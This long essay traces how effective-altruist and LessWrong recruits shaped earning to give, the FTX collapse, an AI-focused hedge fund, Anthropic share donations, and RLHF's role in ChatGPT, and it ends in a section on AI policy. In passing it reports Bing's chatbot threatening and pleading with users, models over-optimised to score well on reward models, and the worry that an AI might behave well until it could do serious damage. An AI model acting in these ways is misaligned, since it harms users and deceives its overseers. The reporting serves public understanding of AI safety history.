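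In 2015, 80,000 Hours announced that it thought only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term, and that this proportion had fallen. In a straw poll of its staff, MacAskill put the right figure at 15% of altruistic graduates from good universities, and a colleague put it at 20%. But only about 10% of people at the movement's main conference planned to earn to give in the long term, so even MacAskill's figure implied that more of them should. EA Forum's *Earning to give* cites a November 2015 article in which Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours urged people to focus more on talent gaps than funding gaps.

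Large donors help explain the change. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to charitable causes since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. An ordinary trader's donation matters less to a field that already has such a large funder.

The new message also misled people. *The career and the community* (2019) describes how talented graduates heard that the movement was short of talent, looked for jobs in it, and became disillusioned when they could not find any. The movement needed experienced specialists, and beginners had to compete with many other applicants. Beginners' situation was therefore closer to the one in the first column of the table, where donating looks better, than the slogan about talent implied.

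The current advice depends more on the individual. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* recommends the path to people who are better suited to a higher-earning job than to working directly on a pressing problem.

### Why trading firms wanted the same people

Jane Street, a trading firm based in New York, makes much of its money by quoting prices at which it will buy and sell. Suppose a contract pays $100 if some event happens, and a trader thinks the chance is 60%. The contract is worth $60 to her on average, so she might offer to buy it at $58 and sell it at $62. If somebody who seems well informed rushes to buy at $62, she should raise her estimate, because their eagerness is evidence that her price is too low.

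LessWrong readers learn the same habits for other reasons. They put explicit probabilities on their beliefs, revise them when evidence arrives, and offer bets to test whether people mean what they say. Hanson, who wrote Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky, was an early advocate of prediction markets, in which people trade contracts much like the one above. Trading firms also look for winners of mathematics contests, as SPARC did. Jane Street writes most of its software in a functional programming language, and MIRI recruited heavily among functional programmers.

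The LessWrong census can't show how many recruits became traders, because it groups traders with economists. Individual careers show that some people took this route, but these are anecdotes, and they over-represent people who became well known for something else.

Some of these people left trading for work on AI. Andrew Critch worked at Jane Street before MIRI hired him in 2015. Zvi Mowshowitz, who once played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, also traded there and now writes a newsletter about AI and its risks. Neel Nanda nearly joined the firm before choosing AI safety internships. The skills that trading firms pay for were useful to all three elsewhere, which fits the objection that good traders have other ways to do good.

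Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, is one of the best-known examples of earning to give. He told the radio station WBUR that after graduating he was earning more than his parents, and that giving away half "seemed like the least I could be doing". He too has since moved from funding other people's work to doing such work himself, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions* describes him as a director at SecureBio Detection, part of a non-profit that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics.

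### Sam Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried took the advice more literally than most. He studied physics at MIT, was interested in animal welfare, and was already a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total well-being they produce. MacAskill met him for lunch in 2012 and suggested that he could do more good by earning money and donating it. He interned at Jane Street, joined the firm after graduating, and gave away a large part of his pay.

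Sam Bankman-Fried left Jane Street in 2017, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with other effective altruists. Alameda's first big profits came from buying bitcoin in the United States and selling it in Asia, where the price was higher. In 2018 many of his colleagues quit, some because of how he managed risk. In 2019 he founded FTX, an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies and left their money on deposit.

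In February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which made grants for work on the long-run future, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. Its staff chose some of the grants, and outsiders chose others on their own judgement. For a few months the fund looked like a second major funder for people who had depended largely on Open Philanthropy.

But FTX had been passing customers' deposits to Alameda, which spent them. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX could not pay and filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's staff resigned. Some grantees never received money the fund had promised them, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators asked other charities to return what they had received. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

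Sam Bankman-Fried's approach to risk drew on a serious argument about donations. A second million dollars improves a person's own life less than the first, so most people sensibly avoid staking everything on one bet. Someone giving to a very large cause has more reason to value each million equally, and so to take risks that a selfish investor would refuse. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he was willing to play repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that the world survives all ten is about 0.1%.

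That reasoning does not explain the fraud, since many traders and donors accept some version of it without stealing. It also does not support gambling with depositors' money without their consent. But the case weakens the claim that earning to give needs only a morally neutral job and a sincere donor, because Bankman-Fried's job stopped being neutral and charities that relied on his money had little way of knowing.

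LessWrong played at most a small part in Sam Bankman-Fried's recruitment. His career path is usually attributed to his utilitarian upbringing and to William MacAskill, which makes him a recruit of effective altruism rather than of a forum. The communities overlapped, and some people around him read rationalist blogs. Critics could fairly blame the rationalist community for sharing his enthusiasm for expected value, but it did not lead him to Jane Street.

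FTX also invested in Anthropic, a frontier laboratory. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish article about the company's stock market listing, describes Bankman-Fried as an early investor through FTX and Alameda. FTX's administrators sold the shares in 2024 to repay creditors, and Jane Street was among the buyers. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026, so each 1% of the company that the administrators still held would have been worth $15 billion.

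### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former Future Fund employee, later became a much larger investor in AI. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* reports that he entered Columbia University at 15, graduated top of his class in 2021, and worked at the Future Fund and then OpenAI. Like Bankman-Fried, he seems to have come up through effective altruism more than LessWrong. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, he published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in which he argued that artificial general intelligence could arrive within years. He then started a hedge fund of the same name, though he had never worked as an investor.

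*Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* (Buchwald, 2026) quotes the fund's premise that AI will be "the dominant driver of global market returns over the next ...". This is a claim about profit, which distinguishes the fund from earning to give. The fund bought shares in companies that make chips and memory, rent out computing or supply power, and took private stakes in Anthropic and the chip start-up MatX. It reportedly gained 270% after fees between January and May 2026.

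The fund had also borrowed heavily to buy shares. A fund that adds $20 billion of loans to $10 billion of investors' money loses 60% of the investors' money if its shares fall by 20%. When AI stocks fell that July, Goldman Sachs demanded repayment. Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’* describes 30 hours in which the fund scrambled to sell about $20 billion of stock, much of it to its rival Citadel at a discount. The article puts the fund's size at roughly $30 billion at the start of July and $8 billion afterwards.

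Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the Financial Times, puts the fund at more than $20 billion before the crisis and more than $10 billion in November. By then Aschenbrenner was discussing a return to borrowing, and the firm was looking for a chief risk officer. Reports also differ about the firm's Anthropic shares. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) says it sold them during the crisis, while Hedgeweek estimates it still held $5 billion worth, so it may have sold only part of the stake.

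The fund was soon investing again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reports a new $400 million bet. *What just happened?* cites an investment of the same size, aimed at a bottleneck in chip production, as evidence that people from AI safety seek out the investments that speed up AI most. One fund is weak evidence about a whole field, but the description fits this fund well because Aschenbrenner expected chips and power to limit AI and invested in companies that supply them.

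### Donations from Anthropic shares

Anthropic's staff have become wealthy without working in finance. In 2025 the company let longer-serving staff each sell back up to $2 million of shares, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026 it let current and former staff sell up to a combined $6 billion of shares. The November listing made much larger donations possible.

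| Source of donations | Estimated value | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | $112 billion at the listing price | 80% of their shares; they can withdraw the pledges |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion at $95 a share | 5% of the company's shares |
| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion | Shares for causes of their choice |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | About $53 billion | Three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff, one for one for newer staff |

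The founders' total comes from KSL. The other values come from UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which reports TechCrunch's estimates. These values use different share prices and may overlap, so they cannot simply be added to the founders' pledges. They are also out of date. At the listing price of $83, the Public Benefit Fund would hold about $71 billion, and Dagens PS reports that the shares fell below that price within days.

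Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of the money is certain. Not all of it will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that wild animal charities are among those preparing for gifts from AI employees.

Just over 60 current and former Anthropic employees have publicly pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, according to Dagens PS, citing the Financial Times. That is equivalent to little more than 1% of the company's 5,300 employees. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* describes the employees and early investors who might give as committed to earning to give, which is too strong for the workforce as a whole. Others may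 give without signing a pledge, and a few early employees could account for much of the $23 billion.

Some staff may have joined mainly for the money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that AI workers are putting money before mission. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company now asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero.

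If even the employees' share arrives, it will weaken the case for new recruits to earn to give. At $125,000 a year for each post, $23 billion would pay for 184,000 years of research, far more than the field could staff. In December 2025, Kaufman argued that if a lot of money will soon reach the same charities, a dollar given before it arrives does more good than one given afterwards, and he said he would probably time his own donations accordingly.

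The prospect of so much money could also affect the charities. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns that they may all start pitching directly to Anthropic staff, or become less honest to raise more. Part of its concern is that grantees in this community could stop being unusually frank with their funders. In an Associated Press article published by KSL, the head of the Wild Animal Initiative said effective altruists had learned from Bankman-Fried's collapse not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But gifts from hundreds of Anthropic employees would all depend on the same share price.

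### When the money speeds up AI

A trader who donates her salary to alignment research probably does little to speed up AI, since her money comes from trading. The effect of investing in AI depends on who sells the shares. When FTX bought shares from Anthropic in a funding round, the company received money it could spend on training models. When FTX's administrators later sold those shares, the money went to FTX's creditors rather than Anthropic. Situational Awareness helps a start-up like MatX directly by investing in it, but buying a chip maker's shares on the stock market mainly pays the previous owner. Such purchases can still make it easier for the chip maker to raise money if they push up the share price.

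An investor can later give the profits to safety work, but by then the company has already been able to use the capital. The delay matters if, as Aschenbrenner argued, very capable AI is only a few years away.

For staff at AI labs, the main question is what they do at work. An engineer who makes Anthropic's models more capable contributes to AI progress before she donates anything. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Staff can reply with MacAskill's replaceability argument, that somebody else would have done their job, but it has the same weakness here as in finance. *What just happened?* points out that the likely competitors in the race to build chatbots also employed researchers who cared about alignment and excused their work in the same way. If all of them had declined, fewer capable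 replacements would have been available.

How much a donation improves safety also depends on who chooses the recipient. People who own shares in an AI company probably think, on average, that building advanced AI is a good idea. They may prefer to fund research that AI companies would have done anyway, which would save the companies money but add little safety. They would also find it harder to fund campaigns to slow AI development, because a successful campaign would probably reduce the value of the shares they have yet to donate.

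## Forum readers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, were early LessWrong users. Several other researchers who developed and spread RLHF, the training method behind ChatGPT, shared the worries about AI common on the forums, but there is little evidence that they were recruited through them. Christiano still defends the work on RLHF as a step towards safe AI. Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in August 2026 that research done in the name of alignment had helped drive the race to build more powerful systems.

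### Who came from the forums

Ngo's essay *What just happened?* describes how these people influenced the laboratories, based on his own memory and what colleagues told him. The table combines his account with public records of their careers.

| Person | Work at frontier laboratories | Link to the forums |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Co-founded DeepMind and started two of its teams, one for AGI safety and one for building AGI | Early LessWrong user who gave talks on the dangers of advanced AI |
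| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI, 2017–2021; joined the board of its foundation in 2026 | Active on LessWrong from 2010; attended MIRI workshops from 2012 |
| Dario Amodei | Ran OpenAI's safety team and led the scaling-up of GPT-3; now heads Anthropic | Discussed AI with Yudkowsky in 2014; no evidence of recruitment |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then DeepMind; later joined the UK's AI Security Institute | Has written on LessWrong; no evidence of recruitment |
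| Jan Leike | DeepMind, OpenAI from 2021, Anthropic from 2024 | Wrote a paper with two MIRI researchers in 2016; no evidence of recruitment |
| John Schulman | OpenAI from its start until 2024; led the team that built ChatGPT | None found |
| Jacob Hilton | WebGPT at OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center | Has written on LessWrong; no evidence of recruitment |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

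Legg finished a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008, before LessWrong opened, so the site cannot have started his interest. Christiano is more likely to have been a forum recruit, because he did his serious alignment research after joining LessWrong's discussions and attending a MIRI workshop. He went to OpenAI after finishing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

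Amodei was the lead author and Schulman a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out safety problems that researchers could study in ordinary machine learning systems. Ngo describes Amodei as still new to the field at the time. Amodei's conversation with Yudkowsky two years earlier shows that he knew the forums' arguments, but it doesn't show that they changed his career.

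Leike studied under Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist who also supervised Legg's thesis, so he may well have come to the subject through university. Ngo does not say how Irving, Schulman or Hilton first became concerned about AI. He cites LessWrong posts by Irving and Hilton, but they wrote those after joining laboratories.

No laboratory seems to have published a count of staff who came through the forums. Ngo recalls that Legg's two teams had trouble recruiting in about 2018 because few people at DeepMind took AGI seriously. The safety team mainly hired people without a traditional machine learning background. That left room for forum readers, though their number is unclear. One commenter on Ngo's essay guessed in passing that 90% of Anthropic's people worked on capabilities. Other people with documented forum links, including Neel Nanda and Victoria Krakovna, have worked on safety at DeepMind.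 Fellowships such as MATS have since sent more recruits to the laboratories.

### How RLHF works

It is very hard to write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns those preferences into a training signal. For a chatbot, the usual steps are:

1. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text from a huge collection of writing.
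2. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
3. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them.
4. The developers train a separate reward model to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means 73%.
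5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that came out of step 2.

The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what people like. If developers push too hard for high scores, the language model produces answers that score well but that people dislike. OpenAI researchers measured this in 2020 when they used RLHF to train models to summarise text. Commenters on Ngo's essay point out that Yudkowsky praised their paper because the researchers had realised that the method would fail if pushed too far and had measured when it did.

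Christiano, Irving and Leike wanted to do more than make chatbots pleasant. They hoped RLHF would lead to scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to check alone. By about 2018 each had a proposal:

- In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among several copies of an AI assistant, and a new assistant learns to imitate the whole group.
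- In Irving's debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges who is right.
- In Leike's recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants trained on human feedback to help them evaluate harder tasks.

Ngo thinks the laboratories took the first step but never properly reached the next. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither went far. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied that it was good science to study the simple method first, because if a debate system seemed to work, researchers would need to know whether the debate had helped or ordinary human ratings would have done just as well.

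### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and two colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project between OpenAI and DeepMind. In the experiments, people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. About 900 of these choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code.

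OpenAI then moved to language models. Irving remembered struggling to get them to follow instructions, until the team decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei made a similar case to the journalist Karen Hao in 2019, saying he wanted a model good enough for people to discuss human values with it and give it feedback. He later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* lists Christiano among the supporters of aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

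In early 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Christiano, Leike, Schulman, Hilton and Carroll Wainwright were co-authors of the InstructGPT paper. MIRI had helped pay for Wainwright's retraining for alignment research in 2018. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. A company could therefore get a more useful product from a much smaller and cheaper model.

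ChatGPT, released in November 2022, built on WebGPT, the web-browsing project from Schulman's team, and also used techniques from InstructGPT.

DeepMind came to language models later. Its most senior scientists expected AGI to need a body, or at least a simulated one. Legg's AGI team worked for a while on Gaia, a huge virtual world where AI agents would hunt and eat each other, hoping to repeat parts of human evolution. As far as Ngo knows, nothing came of it.

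Irving changed DeepMind's direction when he arrived from OpenAI. He knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, but he could not say so. He argued that AI could learn about the world from text because the people who wrote it had bodies and experience. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected this to fail because it seemed too easy, but later said "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo considers Sparrow important to the development of Gemini, Google's main line of models.

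Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), describes training an AI assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. It argued that alignment research had been speculative because there were no capable general models to study, and that now there were. Ngo finds this absurd because Anthropic was building the kind of system it then needed to align. Anthropic later replaced some of the human ratings with ratings by another AI model, which made the process cheaper to scale. Ngo does credit the company for not releasing its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out.

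### How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He argued that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging what it does, so somebody had to find out how to train models on those judgements. He did not claim that every improvement to RLHF was good for safety. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people can misjudge the consequences of an action and an AI might behave well until it could do serious damage.

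Christiano also thought RLHF mattered little to the laboratories' profits. He argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on well-written conversations. In terms of the steps above, he thought step 2 could have achieved most of what steps 3 to 5 did.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this baffling. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

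In another reply on the same post, a commenter questioned how much difference Christiano's work had made, even if RLHF was important. Schulman was already an expert in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. The commenter thought Schulman's team would obviously have tried RLHF or something just as good. If so, the alignment researchers may have made ChatGPT arrive only slightly sooner. But the commenter was also guessing, and Schulman's team included people who had joined for safety reasons.

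Ngo argues against Christiano that RLHF can hardly have been a minor detail, since raters preferred a tiny InstructGPT model trained with it to a huge model trained without it. The comparison is less decisive if the larger model was ordinary GPT-3, because it would then measure the combined effect of RLHF and supervised fine-tuning, and Christiano claims that supervised fine-tuning would have been nearly enough. Ngo cites a chart in the InstructGPT paper to say that the larger model had also had supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI's announcement describes it simply as GPT-3.

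Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, objected that InstructGPT had learned to please a particular group of raters, so ratings from that group may exaggerate how much better it was. Ngo first replied that this didn't change his point much, but when another commenter pressed him, he agreed that it might considerably reduce the hundredfold advantage. He also cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF and which became notorious in early 2023 for threatening and pleading with its users. This single example suggests that RLHF helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, but Bing's developers might have fixed their chatbot in other ways.

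On this evidence, RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably better, and alignment researchers did much of the work that made RLHF practical. It's much less clear how long the industry would have taken to do that work without them.

### Ngo's charge and the replies

Ngo thinks the distinction between alignment research and capabilities work has lost most of its meaning, because researchers at all three laboratories found safety reasons for projects, such as RLHF, that an ambitious company would have wanted anyway. Some said they needed stronger models to do good safety research. Others said that language models were a safer route to AGI than the game-playing agents DeepMind preferred, or that someone else would build a chatbot if they didn't.

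Ngo includes himself in the criticism. He joined DeepMind in 2018, left in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, and went to OpenAI in 2021. He says money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he went. He once downvoted a LessWrong post critical of OpenAI, apparently because he feared it would alienate the company. He also can find no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, and he thinks Christiano's good reputation made other people trust OpenAI's plans.

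One argument for moving faster is that waiting can create what AI researchers call an overhang. Suppose a laboratory could reach a given level of capability either now or in two years, and the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year. If the laboratory waits, there will be four times as many chips when it gets there, so the next advances may come much faster. Reaching that level early could give people longer to study such systems before more dangerous ones appear. Christiano used this argument in defence of RLHF. He said he would much rather the first training run for world-changing AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since companies already spending heavily would have less room to speed up suddenly.

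Ngo objects that people used the argument to justify speeding up almost everything, including algorithms, investment and public awareness of what AI could do. Each time, they assumed something else would limit progress. The supply of chips was the most plausible limit, but the AI boom has since drawn enormous sums into chips as well.

A defender replied that the argument was only that progress would be slower once advanced AI was close, not that advanced AI would arrive later. That could still be true even if AI began improving its own software, because it would have fewer chips to run on. Another commenter answered that investment in chips now seems likely to grow fastest around the time AI takes over AI research, which would make the earlier speed-up very badly timed. Marks, who defended much of Christiano's record, agreed that the overhang arguments look weak in retrospect.

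Marks's main complaint was that Ngo had counted only the harms. Current models usually don't do the damage they could, and they write out much of their reasoning in words people can read. Marks thinks safety research helped bring this about, and he wanted those benefits weighed against faster progress. Ngo replied that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated aims should not have great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account.

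Several commenters thought this let him avoid the hard part. Many of the people he criticises never said that faster progress was harmless, only that other benefits outweighed the harm, so he would have to estimate the size of both to show that their reasoning failed. One reader also suggested that people had made different choices because they honestly disagreed about how hard alignment is, not because they were deceiving themselves.

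Ngo retracted his essay's accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the 2020 scaling-laws paper. The paper showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters, and it helped persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible. One commenter had pointed to evidence that OpenAI delayed the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo remained puzzled that the paper came out if Amodei, who led the team, was against it.

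He also said that Yudkowsky's praise for the work on summaries moved him somewhat towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight. The concession is significant because Yudkowsky was among the people least likely to excuse a lab's commercial ambitions.

Some measurements support Ngo's claim that the two kinds of research overlap. About half the safety tests examined in *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study, were highly correlated with general capability, according to a co-author. A laboratory could improve its score on these tests, which include tests of how well a model matches human preferences, just by making the model more capable. The other half were less closely tied to capability, so researchers can still find work that mainly helps safety.

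Ngo makes a good case that people who cared about alignment were central to all three labs' early chatbots. His evidence about their motives is weaker, because a researcher who sincerely thought alignment required capable models would have made many of the same choices as one looking for an excuse to build them.

### The case for and against taking a laboratory job

In a 2023 review of the case for working at a leading AI laboratory, 80,000 Hours concluded that "it's complicated". It thought a leading laboratory might be crucial to preventing a catastrophe if it was careful, but might cause one if it was careless or unlucky. The charity preferred slower progress overall, to leave more time to reduce the risks, but doubted that every job advancing capabilities was harmful. It asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should consider such jobs, and the 11 who replied disagreed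 with one another.

The charity's advice depended heavily on the job. Safety research, information security and work on internal policy could directly reduce risk. The charity advised against jobs that make training very large models more efficient, unless the applicant felt very confident that the laboratory was a force for good. It was also wary of marketing, fundraising and commercial work, which tend to add to the hype. Critics complained that its job board listed IT support and product engineering posts at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety.

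80,000 Hours thought the skills, contacts and reputation a young researcher gained from the job would usually matter more than its immediate effect. But people also absorb the views of their colleagues. The charity recommended keeping friends outside the company and having six to twelve months' savings so that leaving was always possible.

Concerned employees may be able to influence their company, though most will not make important decisions. 80,000 Hours suggested that they could become part of its "conscience". In the comments on Ngo's essay, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff described one modest success. In about 2018, the company advised researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. After months of persuasion by employees, it became less reluctant to let them discuss the risks, and its safety team could publish more.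 The resistance had come more from middle managers than from the company's leaders.

Marks, who works at Anthropic, does not think influence is a good reason to join the company. He says its leaders generally respond to good arguments, so one more sympathetic employee adds little, and that staff will lose bargaining power as AI does more of the research. He thinks it very unlikely that someone who wants to improve the world should work on speeding up their favourite AI company. He recommends outside organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, the American and British government institutes, or an AI lab's safety team.

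Laboratories offer access to the newest models, which matters for studying problems that appear only in capable systems. Marks also thinks many safety researchers need some experience with the models companies sell, to learn which methods work in practice. But a company will pay for safety work that improves its product whether or not an idealistic researcher joins. Such a researcher may add more by studying obscure problems with no commercial value, which are harder to work on inside a company.

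Irving, who has since left for a government institute, thought the arguments for safety work in laboratories were right in many cases, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day". He had hoped the gains in safety would outweigh the risk from faster progress.

Employees can also warn the public, although a new recruit may never see the most sensitive work. A whistleblower can usually do this only once, because the company is likely to keep them away from secrets afterwards. It is also hard to know when to speak, because ambiguous evidence may not convince anyone outside the field and waiting for unmistakable proof may take too long.

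People who turn these jobs down get little recognition for it. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, says that in early 2023 his colleagues discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable. The group decided not to publish or pursue them, and then struggled to keep staff and raise money. Kulveit thinks it could have become richer and better known if it had. He also says the public listens to people who joined OpenAI and then left in protest, while someone wise enough never to join would probably go unnoticed.

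### Departures from OpenAI, and a return

OpenAI's Superalignment team was a test of the argument that safety researchers can influence an AI company from inside. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. That public promise made the two leaders unusually well placed to influence OpenAI, but both left in May 2024 and the company dissolved the team. Leike, who moved to Anthropic, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his researchers had struggled to get the computing power they needed.

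Their warnings reached far more people than a LessWrong post would have. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had resigned a month earlier and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the press reported the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

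In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Hilton, Wainwright and William Saunders, another member of the WebGPT project, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* with other current and former laboratory staff. They asked companies to let employees raise safety concerns publicly. Wainwright had contributed to InstructGPT at OpenAI, and he drew on his experience there to call for more openness.

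People who spoke out are easier to count than those who stayed quiet. Ngo believes that working at OpenAI made him and Kokotajlo better at dealing with powerful people who mislead others, but made most of the company's alignment researchers worse at it. He claims little credit for his own departure, which followed the closure of his team. A laboratory can also benefit from respected researchers' reputations for years before any of them leaves.

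In July 2026, laboratory staff signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing a joint letter is a smaller personal sacrifice than resigning, and signatories keep their access. It also puts less pressure on a company than losing a team leader, because the signatories continue to work there.

By September 2026 Christiano had returned to OpenAI, this time as an appointee to the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the non-profit received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured, and it has direct power over safety decisions through the committee. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt the release of a model.

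In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it substantially if it acted well, and he asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

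This is a stronger position than most employees ever have, but it has clear limits. The foundation's board can appoint and replace all the company's directors, but the two boards have almost the same members, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Christiano has no vote on the company's board. One commenter on his statement pointed out that much of the danger comes from training a model and using it internally, before there is a release to halt. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. While he holds both positions, he will take no part in the center's work on matters involving OpenAI or in any of its evaluations of AI models.

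His appointment also reopened the question of whether insiders can speak freely. Asked in the comments, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard leaving agreement and had never disclosed this publicly. He said he had owned no OpenAI shares since before he joined the government. Some commenters found his explanation reasonable and trusted him to resign and say why if the role proved ineffective. Others thought it sensible for some people to give up speaking publicly in return for influence while other people stayed independent. Ngo saw the appointment as a commitment not to discuss the company honestly, and resigned from the online workspace of Constellation, a Berkeley research centre where Christiano's ideas have been influential.

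## Government, policy institutes and public campaigns

Yudkowsky's 2009 plan for LessWrong included roles for theorists and donors but not for officials, and few forum recruits seem to have gone into policy in the following decade. The number grew once donors began paying for institutes and fellowships, and again after ChatGPT got politicians interested in AI. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two prominent alignment researchers, took senior posts at the government bodies that test AI models, Christiano at the American one and Irving at the British one. By late 2026 the American body had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

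### Why policy came late

*Big Picture AI Safety* collects 17 interviews conducted in 2023 and early 2024 with people in the field. Three interviewees thought the movement had underestimated governments and public opinion. For years most people in AI safety considered policy a dead end. They expected to solve the technical problem themselves and hoped that whoever built the first very capable AI would use the solution. Jamie Bernardi, one of the three, attributed this view to a general mistrust of governments among rationalists, a lack of faith in people's ability to coordinate, and a dislike of consensus views.

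Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, had the less flattering explanation that people wanted the answer to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. Both explanations are plausible for readers drawn by an unsolved mathematical problem. The old view was also more reasonable at the time than it looks now, because a politician in 2012 had little reason to regulate machines that nobody knew how to build. MIRI's staff could have made that case, but none were available for an interview.

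Technical training is still poor preparation for government. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and learned that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make rules. Only a minority of the interviews were about governance, so this evidence is impressionistic. The interviewees thought people had to learn much of this on the job, and recommended placing them directly in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks.

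### The institutions that opened the way

| Year | Institution | What it does |
|---|---|---|
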